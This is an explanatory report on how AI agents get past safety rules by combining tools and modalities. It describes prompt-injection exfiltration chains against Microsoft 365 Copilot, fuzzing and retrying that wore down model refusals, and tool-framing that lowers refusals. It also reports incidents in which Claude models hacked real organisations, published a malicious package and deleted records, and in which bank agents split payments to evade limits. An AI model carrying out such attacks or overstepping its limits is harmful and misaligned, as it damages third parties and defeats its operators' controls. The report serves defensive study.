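# Safety policies that break when AI tools and modalities are combined

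## How rules are attached to tools, and how combinations escape them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it finishes a task. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software, such as reading a file, fetching a web page or sending a message. Model developers and the companies that deploy the models attach safety rules to these tools and to the model itself, but many of the rules cover only one tool or one kind of input. An agent can therefore follow every rule and still, by combining tools or inputs, do something the rules were meant to prevent. Computer security has long had a similar problem, because programs that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The problem is harder to manage with agents because the model picks the tools and their order while it works, so nobody can review the sequence beforehand.

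### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single turn of that loop. The model starts from a record of the user's request and every earlier call and result. It then either finishes with an answer or names a tool and the arguments to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the call, which may change a file, a calendar or a bank balance, and adds the result to the record. The model's next choice depends on the whole record. A series of calls is a tool chain when later calls use what earlier ones returned or changed.

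Agents reach most outside services through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) illustrates the protocol with a travel assistant that draws on several services. The assistant takes one short request and works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary. The guide warns that services with no direct link to each other can still receive each other's information, because the software between them passes it along.

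The record can include more than text. Current agents handle several modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, image, audio or video) in one task. A screenshot or scanned invoice can contain written instructions, just as an email can, but a filter that examines only typed text will miss them.

### Where the rules sit

Rules reach an agent at several layers. The deepest is the model's training, where the developer teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. These refusals apply wherever the model is used, but they are only tendencies. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, training and instructions can shape what a model tends to do, but only limits on its surroundings can set firm bounds on what it is able to do.

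The operator, the company that builds a product on the model, adds its own written instructions. A travel company might tell its customer-service agent never to cancel a non-refundable reservation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points to a weakness in this arrangement as it appears in common test environments. The cancellation tool accepts any correctly formatted request, so the rule exists only in the instructions the model has read. If the model misapplies the rule, the cancellation goes through without an error.

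Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that examine the main model's inputs or outputs. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, pass tool calls through software that can inspect a tool's result before the main model reads it.

Tool permissions determine which calls may run. In Claude Code, users can set rules that allow a tool, deny it, or require the agent to ask first. The software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic says that in manual mode the agent starts with permission only to read, and asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions in the user's place.

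The last layer consists of the sandbox and the network limits, through which the operating system restricts the files a program can touch and the addresses it can contact. The two restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secret files it can read, and that without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and gain network access. So even within a single layer, a rule that looks complete may work only while another rule is in force.

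These layers do not all cover the same tools, and finding the limits of each takes careful reading. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. Anthropic states in the documentation that a file-reading ban in the sandbox settings does not stop the agent's separate file-reading tool, and that the sandbox's list of approved domains does not restrict the agent's web-fetching tool. Those tools follow the permission rules instead, so if an administrator bans reading a file only in the sandbox settings, the file-reading tool can still read it. A University of Vermont guide describes two paths to the same files, where a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

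The layers also work from different information. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, notes that a traditional firewall cannot inspect the intent behind a message, while a model's safety filter cannot detect the effects of a tool call.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Some of these failures need no attacker, but many of the best-known ones involve one. The attacker usually uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in content the model reads so that it follows them as if the user had given them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a third party who misleads the system into following malicious instructions or revealing sensitive information. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a visitor as a command.

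The weakness arises because the loop puts the user's request, the operator's instructions and the text of a stranger's web page into one sequence for the model to process. Models are good at following instructions, but they cannot reliably tell from that sequence whose instructions to follow. An agent asked to summarise a page may treat an instruction on the page as part of its task.

In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). That summer, Anthropic staff said they had mitigated nearly every such attack on Claude Code. Willison wrote that he would love to believe this, but asked for more independent confirmation.

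*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker use prompt injection to steal a user's data. The agent has access to private data. It reads untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written or altered. And it can communicate with the outside, for example by sending a message or loading an image from an address the attacker chose. Willison cites products in which researchers had recently demonstrated such attacks, including Microsoft 365 Copilot.

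The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. An agent that holds private data and reads hostile text but has no outside channel may give a wrong answer or spoil a file, but it can't send the data anywhere. If an agent has private data and an outside channel but reads no untrusted content, strangers have no way to instruct it. An agent that reads and posts on the open web but holds no private data has nothing worth stealing. Any two conditions can therefore be tolerable, but only with respect to data theft. An agent can delete the wrong folder without meeting any of the three. A single connector may also supply all three conditions, since an email account contains private messages, accepts mail from anyone and can send it.

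Willison advises cutting one of the three, and he considers outside communication the easiest to give up. OpenAI doesn't guarantee protection against injection, but it offers a setting that takes this approach. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits outbound network requests, which means losing some useful features. On personal accounts, connectors may still use data they have already synced, but live access and write actions are off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Even with the setting on, a hidden instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer.

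### A file reader and a web client

A harmful combination can be as small as two tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one tool that reads files and another that exchanges data with web servers. Each tool passes its own security check, but together they let the agent read an internal document and send its contents to an outside server.

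A tool policy is the set of rules attached to one tool. In the scheme of Schneider and colleagues, it records six things: the security controls that apply, the highest sensitivity of data the tool handles, whether that data must stay inside the organisation, whether the tool sends or receives, which parts of the network it may run in, and how long a session may last. Their file reader handles confidential data and moves it only internally, while their web client handles public data and may send it out. The file reader can open a confidential document and pass the text to the model without the text leaving the organisation. The web client can then send that text to a server, and unless something has marked the text as confidential, the call looks like any other.

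The failure came from an assumption in the web client's policy, which describes the client as a tool for public data. That was its intended use, but no check enforces this limit once the model can pass the client text from anywhere. A per-call check, which judges each call without regard to the others, has no place to record where the text came from. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this practice per-action authorization, in which a guard approves each call in isolation and the system treats the whole series as approved because each call was.

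This kind of harm can also occur when data stays inside the organisation. Schneider and colleagues describe a database tool cleared for confidential records and a planning tool cleared only for ordinary internal ones. Each tool works properly alone, but when the model copies a confidential record into a plan, the planning tool handles that record without the access controls it requires.

Pandey and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a scheduling assistant may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting but Wednesday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is allowed on its own, but the choice between them depends on the secret, and an inspector would have to compare the two runs to notice. Formal proofs have concentrated on this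 sort of case.

An organisation could try to review combinations in advance, but the number rises quickly. Schneider and colleagues built a catalogue of 32 tools, a modest set for an agent that writes code and has access to company systems. It contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs, 32 × 31 × 30 / 6 = 4,960 sets of three, and 35,960 sets of four. If order matters, as it does when one tool's output feeds the next, the number of pairs doubles to 992. Most of these combinations are presumably harmless, but a reviewer would still have to consider them. The counts also leave out the data, and whether a combination is acceptable can depend on what the tools handle. The file reader and the web client, for example, are an acceptable pair while the agent reads only public documents.

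Reviewing pairs would not be enough in any case. The trifecta is a set of three in which every pair may pass.

The maintainers of MCP reached a similar view of the hints that the protocol lets a tool's maker attach, for example that the tool only reads, may destroy something, or deals with the outside world. A March 2026 post on the protocol's blog argues that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else is in the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Users routinely combine tools from several suppliers, and no supplier knows what the others have provided.

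### Gaps, conflicts and refusals that do not carry over

Rules that work separately can fail together in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

A policy gap is a combination of permitted actions that no rule covers, such as using the file reader and the web client together. Anthropic has described another example in Claude Cowork. The product's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which it needed to run. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the agent upload other files through that approved address to an attacker's account. The rules allowed this because they checked only the destination. Anthropic concluded that approving an address amounts to approving everything one can do there, and it added a check on whose account a request uses. Gaps are usually repaired this way, by adding the missing rule, but someone has to notice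 the gap first.

Adding more rules does not resolve a policy conflict, in which two rules cannot both be met or one rule removes what another relies on. Schneider and colleagues give an example of the first kind, in which a tool whose data must stay inside the organisation is chained with a tool explicitly permitted to operate on the public internet. The second kind is easier to overlook. Anthropic isolated Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and processes, so that the agent could not reach the rest of the user's machine. This isolation also kept out the monitoring software that corporate security teams run on employees' computers, although both measures were sensible. Administrators can now retrieve activity logs afterwards, which Anthropic concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Someone has to decide which rule gives way in such a conflict,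 or the outcome will depend on the software's defaults.

The remaining failure lies in the model, which may refuse a request in one form but not in another. A model that declines to explain something harmful in a conversation may still do it through a series of clicks or tool calls, for example when operating a browser. It may also comply when the request arrives as words inside a picture, which can get past safeguards built for text. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on both problems. Much of that research predates 2025, so it identifies a weakness to test for but provides little evidence of how strong it is in current models. Even if the written rule is complete and consistent, an operator cannot ensure that the model recognises the same request in a different form by editing a permission list.

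Several kinds of evidence bear on these failures, and each supports different conclusions. A flaw in real software proves that a combination got past the safeguards of a product people use, but doesn't show how often that happens. Controlled comparisons give a model the same request with and without tools, or as text and as an image, so they come closest to isolating a cause. Researchers' attacks show that a failure can be triggered, but their success rates depend heavily on the attacker's effort and the choice of models. Published policies show what a developer has written down, which may differ from how the product behaves. Proofs apply to every system that meets their assumptions, but don't establish whether a given product does. Tests of defences are perhaps the easiest to overinterpret, because even a defence that stops every attack has been tested only against attacks the testers thought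 of.

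## Failures found in real software

Most public evidence of flaws in agents comes from security teams that break one product and describe how. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence because it reports the results of running the same procedure on many applications. A group at Sun Yat-sen University in China ran its testing program, also called ChainFuzzer, on 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. The group confirmed 365 flaws across 19 of the applications, and 302 of those flaws (82.7%) needed more than one tool.

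### How ChainFuzzer confirms a flaw

Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is a sensible part of the job, but together they turn a stranger's text into a running program. In security terms, the download is the source, where sensitive or untrusted data enters the chain, and the tool that runs the file is the sink, where that data can do harm.

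ChainFuzzer first searches the code of each tool for calls to a short list of dangerous functions, such as those that run shell commands or query a database. A tool counts as a sink only if its input can reach such a call, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. Of the 998 tools, 199 qualified. ChainFuzzer then looks for other tools that could pass data to these sinks. For example, one tool may return a web address that another accepts, or write a file that another reads later. Matching tools by format alone produces many chains that no real task would involve, so a language model discards the implausible ones, which left 2,388 candidate chains. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found every link correct in 183.

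A plausible chain becomes a flaw only if the agent makes the calls in that order. In the same sample of 200 chains, the agent made the intended calls in only 27% of runs when given the first version of the request. ChainFuzzer compares what the agent did with what the chain requires and revises the request, for instance by adding a step that creates a missing file. After revision, the figure was 95%.

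ChainFuzzer then plants a harmful input at the source and monitors the sink. For most kinds of sink, it records a flaw only when it observes an effect, such as a request to a forbidden internal address. For tools that run shell commands, it records a flaw if the planted text reaches the command call. This weaker test accounts for 121 of the 365 flaws, about a third, though a command call that contains an attacker's text is rarely harmless.

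All the applications ran on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. When the model refused a harmful input, ChainFuzzer altered the input and tried again. In a sample of 100 confirmed flaws, unaltered inputs worked in 18% of trials and altered ones in 89%. The sample contained only flaws that ChainFuzzer had already triggered, so neither number estimates how often an attack on these applications would succeed. The gap still suggests that the model's refusals were often the main barrier between source and sink, and that altering the input and retrying was usually enough to get past them.

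### What lies behind the 82.7%

Wu and colleagues found their applications by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for popular agent projects. They kept those that could use several tools and had at least 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Because the sample excluded applications with only one tool, it can't be used to estimate how common multi-tool flaws are in AI software generally. Several of the 20 applications, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, are also frameworks that developers build on. A company that deploys one may turn off the tool that runs code or block most network traffic, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some chains would then fail.

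The counting method matters at least as much. The 365 flaws end at only 199 sink tools, so at least 166 of them end at a tool that already accounts for another flaw. If ten tools can pass input to one unsafe command runner, the count may include ten multi-tool flaws but only one single-tool flaw, although the developer could remove them all by repairing the command runner. The 82.7% therefore partly measures how many routes lead to each dangerous tool. Wu and colleagues recommend repairing individual tools, for example by having a command tool accept only a fixed template with checked values. They also recommend tracking where data came from, which addresses the combination itself.

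The choice of flaw types probably pushes the share in the other direction. ChainFuzzer looks for five types, all familiar from ordinary web software: running an attacker's commands, running an attacker's code, sending requests to internal addresses, altering database queries, and altering page templates. Each ends in a function call that a program can recognise in the code. The file reader and web client of the previous section would not qualify, because ChainFuzzer counts a network request only if it goes to a restricted internal address. The count therefore leaves out much of the data theft that combinations allow, including the kind researchers have demonstrated on Microsoft's products.

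The harmful input came from the user in 225 of the 365 flaws and from outside content, such as a web page or a stored file, in the other 140. Wu and colleagues assume a malicious user of an agent that runs on someone else's server. That is a real danger for a company that offers an agent to the public, but getting your own agent to run a command on your own computer is hardly an attack. The 140 flaws are closer to prompt injection, where the user is the victim. Wu and colleagues report no confirmations from the applications' developers for either group.

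Wu and colleagues' results give a good reason to test tools together. When they switched off the part of ChainFuzzer that builds chains, it found 63 flaws instead of 365 and missed two of the five types entirely. A reviewer who checked these applications one tool at a time would also have found far fewer flaws.

### Flaws between connectors

ChainFuzzer tests the tools that come with an application. Users also add connectors from other suppliers, and there is less evidence about flaws that arise when those are combined. Wu and colleagues cite *Mind Your Server*, a 2025 study of the MCP ecosystem by Zhao, Hou and others, which examined how outside tools can together expose private data. This combination is the lethal trifecta, and each of its conditions may come from a different supplier.

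Flaws that arise from combining tools are probably under-reported. Public catalogues list each vulnerability under a product, and that product's maker usually fixes it. If a mail connector and a calendar connector each work as designed but are unsafe together, neither maker has a defect to fix, and the person who installed both may not know there is anything to report. Almost all the well-documented cases come from products in which one company owns every part, which makes the failures easier to study and a little less excusable.

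### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is the best documented of these products. Researchers have broken it several times since 2025, so we can see what happened after each repair. Copilot can search a user's email, calendar and files. It works with the user's own permissions, so a successful attack can expose anything the user is allowed to see, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Strangers can give it text to read by emailing the user.

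Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot, in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, and the request sent the data out of the organisation. Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, named the technique "LLM Scope Violation". The term means that text from outside an organisation gets the model to use data from inside it.

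*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's protections at several points along this route. A classifier meant to recognise injected instructions missed the email. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links in a less common notation. The browser fetched images automatically, and Microsoft kept a list of allowed domains meant to limit them to safe sources. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that works as a proxy, fetching content from other servers on request.

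Like the network rule in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the domain list failed because it checked only the destination. The approved Teams address forwarded requests, so the image rule was only as strict as that address's own rules about where to forward them. The people who approved it presumably assumed data would stop there.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft's advisory called the flaw "AI command injection". Customers had nothing to install, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft also said that attackers had not reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

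Aim presented EchoLeak as a world first, while Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair. EchoLeak was new in needing no click from the user and in the number of protections it defeated, but it followed a familiar route from hostile text to private data to an outside address.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

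Dolev Taler, a researcher at the security company Varonis, found an attack called Reprompt that stole data from Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot, after a single click on a link. Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) showed that one click was also enough in the business version, even though Microsoft gives it additional guardrails. The attack could take emails, meeting details, files and the one-time codes that people use to log in.

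SearchLeak combined three weaknesses. The first was that Copilot treated instructions in the search-query part of a link as though the user had typed them. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that screen for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it. The second weakness was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Copilot's pages had a sanitiser, a filter that strips dangerous elements, but it protects a user only if it finishes before the browser acts on those elements. The third weakness was that an attacker could make the servers of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, send a request to an outside address.

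Each part of the system relied on another. The link filter trusted Microsoft's domain and had no information about what Copilot would do with the text. The rules on where a page could send data trusted Bing, and Bing's servers would make a request regardless of what the address contained. TechRadar reported that the three weaknesses could do little harm separately. Web developers have long known about race conditions and misdirected server requests, and how to fix them. Copilot added a component that would collect the private data and place it in the request.

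SearchLeak also shows that severity ratings for the same flaw can differ. Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5 on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft's score was lower because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). TechRadar gave the rating as "10/10 critical", which matches neither score. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists two scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 and 7.5. Labels and scores are separate judgements, so a flaw labelled critical can have a medium score. Comparing flaws by severity therefore requires knowing which rating a news story has used.

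Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in June 2026. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) mentions no reports of active exploitation.

In August 2026 Varonis published another attack chain, CoSnitch. It combined malicious links with Copilot's persistent memory, the notes the assistant keeps between conversations, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its servers. Persistent memory is a problem for any safeguard that examines one conversation at a time, because an instruction can enter in one session and take effect in another. By then it may look like something the user asked Copilot to remember.

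### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 the team that found EchoLeak reported three more zero-click chains under the collective name *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. Like EchoLeak, all three chains began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question, and Microsoft's injection filter stopped none of them. They differed in how the data got out.

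In one chain, Copilot put confidential data into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing's servers passed the request to an outside server. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian report on the disclosure, that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed a click. Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak in June, and Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The June repair evidently stopped the SearchLeak chain but did not prevent data from leaving through Bing.

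Another chain, which used documents, shows the clearest policy gap of the series. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to the user's storage, where Microsoft's servers process them in the background. The researchers got Copilot to save a document that contained a link with confidential data in it, and the background processing sent that data outside the organisation. In Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. Neither filters on Copilot's answers nor browser restrictions could stop it, because the request came from a different system at a later time. Saving a file in company storage looks like an internal action, but here it sent data outside because another system read the file.

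The remaining chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that these sandboxes had no network traffic in or out, but the researchers got around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. This is closer to an ordinary defect, since a single component failed to do what its maker had promised. The combination still matters, because running code on confidential data is acceptable only if the sandbox keeps that data from leaving.

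Microsoft patched the code interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. The last repair came between 87 and 109 days after Cato's report. Faisal (2026) writes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that customers have nothing to install. The code interpreter flaw has a CVSS score of 8.6, raised from an initial 7.4, and Faisal reports that Microsoft rated it critical. Scores for the other two flaws were not yet public at disclosure. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Agent Builder can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

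Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can presumably do the same, so defenders should expect finding new exits to take less effort over time.

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but the record supports it on one point, which is that hostile text reached Copilot and redirected it in 2025 and again in 2026. Between those dates, Copilot gained new abilities with images, files and code, and researchers used each one to get data out. Fixing these leaks is worthwhile because each fix removed a working attack, but fixes won't stop new attacks while Copilot keeps gaining tools and still can't tell a stranger's instructions from its user's.

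Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. This is only partly reassuring, because in the image and document chains the final request came from Microsoft's servers, so a customer who searched its own network records might find nothing unusual. Microsoft is best placed to look for attacks, but its clear statement that attackers did not reach user data was about EchoLeak, not these chains.

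### Claude models on the open internet

Combinations can also fail without an attacker. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic said the first three incidents it reported involved the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

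The tests depended on that connection being closed. Anthropic had removed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure what they could do. The instructions also did not state which systems were in scope. Both decisions are defensible in a sealed environment, where a model can reach only the machines that the testers built. But with the connection open, no other safeguard was in place to stop an attack on an outside party's systems. TechSpot attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, and quotes Anthropic's description of a "failure of operational security".

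In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise to reach the internet. After many attempts, it opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python code, and published a malicious software package there. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

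Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and went on to break into outside systems. That incident came to light only in August.

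The misconfiguration explains how the models reached these systems. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked, and nothing in the evidence suggests otherwise. In July, Anthropic also used the misconfiguration to explain why the models attacked, since they had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a readiness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

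To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original tool calls, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated such results as signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that the original never got. But the original did address the issue, describing the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions.

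A further experiment is more persuasive because it changed one thing at a time. Anthropic returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real, and let the model continue. In 88% of runs, up from about 11%, the model acknowledged that its target might be real, but it went ahead with the attack in roughly 45% of runs with or without the edits. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

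Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. This matters beyond hacking tests because operators commonly put their rules in the instructions at the start of a task, and an agent may take hundreds of actions after reading them. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800.

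Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented much of that incident, whereas for Mythos 5 they would have had to be unusually blunt or very recent.

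In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A misconfigured network therefore can't explain those actions, although the model was again running without its usual safeguards.

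Anthropic then found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's account of its surroundings, which wrongly described everything as simulated.

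Anthropic was assessing its own products and has an interest in how the public divides the blame between its models and a partner's network. The revision went against that interest by moving more of the responsibility onto the models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done. It considers incidents like these unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

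### How often it happens

These cases do not establish a base rate, the share of agents or tasks in which a combination of tools causes harm. Five named attacks on Copilot do not show that it is less safe than its competitors, because researchers prefer to study widely used products, and a team that studies an obscure assistant or finds nothing has little to publish.

The named attacks are also only part of a longer list. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of another security vendor, described an attack in which a malicious document led Copilot to start its code interpreter, break out of the sandbox and open a channel to a human attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50517* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, describes in one sentence a Copilot flaw with a score of 9.9, higher than either score for EchoLeak. Security vendors decide which findings get a name and a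 detailed account, and a chain that crosses several products makes a better story than an error in one piece of code. Published cases may therefore exaggerate the share of flaws that come from combinations, even if they understate the total.

Anthropic's disclosures come closest to giving a failure rate. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That search missed some relevant records, which is why the January incident emerged later. A much wider search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. But when Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, with no solution inside the permitted scope, the same model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because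 the models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time.

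## The same request with and without tools

To test whether access to tools changes a model's behaviour, researchers send it the same harmful request twice, once as plain chat and once with tools available, and compare what it does. Failures in real products don't show this, because a model that does harm with tools might also have agreed to help in an ordinary conversation.

This design, called pairing, compares each request with itself. Models refuse some requests almost always and others almost never, so if the chat test contained more blatant requests than the tool test, refusal rates would differ even if tools had no effect. Suppose that out of 100 paired requests, a model refuses 30 only in chat and 5 only with tools, and treats the other 65 alike. Those 65 don't show whether tools make refusal more or less likely. McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for such data, measures how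 likely a split as uneven as 30 to 5 would be by chance.

If chance cannot explain why the responses changed when tools were added, something else that differed between the two versions of the request must have caused the change. The cause may be the tools themselves, but researchers who add tools often also reword the request or score the responses differently, and either of those could produce the change.

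### Adding tools to a payment task

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models in a simulated bank where no transfer may exceed $1,000 and nobody may split a larger payment to get around the limit. Each model received the same prompts and rules without tools, with a transfer tool that let forbidden payments through, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. None of the requests was an attack. Some were plain, while others called the payment an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency. There were 50 requests of each of these five kinds, for a total of 1,500 runs across both models and all three settings.

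Without tools, Llama 3.1 never suggested breaking a rule. With tools, it broke one or tried to in 63% of runs on the plain requests, 85% on the internal adjustments and 12% on the emergencies. Mistral 7B followed the rules on every plain request but had a 76% violation rate on the internal adjustments.

In Yu and colleagues' detailed results, Mistral without tools gave rule-breaking advice on 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergencies, although they report in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools. Mistral also broke the rules in 18% of the emergencies with tools, so the tools made no measurable difference for those requests.

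The agents also devised workarounds on their own. When asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction, a model without tools refused and cited the limit. With tools, it announced and made two separate transfers of $1,000. Both would have passed a per-call check on the amount. Only the rule against splitting payments prohibited the pair, and the model had received that rule in its policy.

Yu and colleagues argue that counting only completed violations misses much of the risk, because Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed one in 41%. The sample sizes suggest that these 100 cases combine both tool settings. If so, I would be cautious about the comparison, because the simulation blocked every forbidden transfer in one of those settings, and completed violations would be half of the attempts by design.

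Both models were also old by the time of the experiment, since Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Mistral 7B from 2023. The main contrast is too large to dismiss, at least for Llama, but it doesn't show how a current model would behave.

### Separating the tools from the wording

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an experiment that changed the wording of the request. It used 1,040 matched pairs across 13 categories of harm. One version of each pair stated a harmful request directly, and the other expressed it as a series of tool operations. When the prompts presented the model as an agent, the second version lowered refusals in all three models:

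| Model | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

By McNemar's test, chance is an unlikely explanation for any of the three. A language model that compared the pairs judged nearly 99% of them equivalent in meaning, so the reworded requests were probably not just milder. However, that model may overlook the same signs of harm as the models under test.

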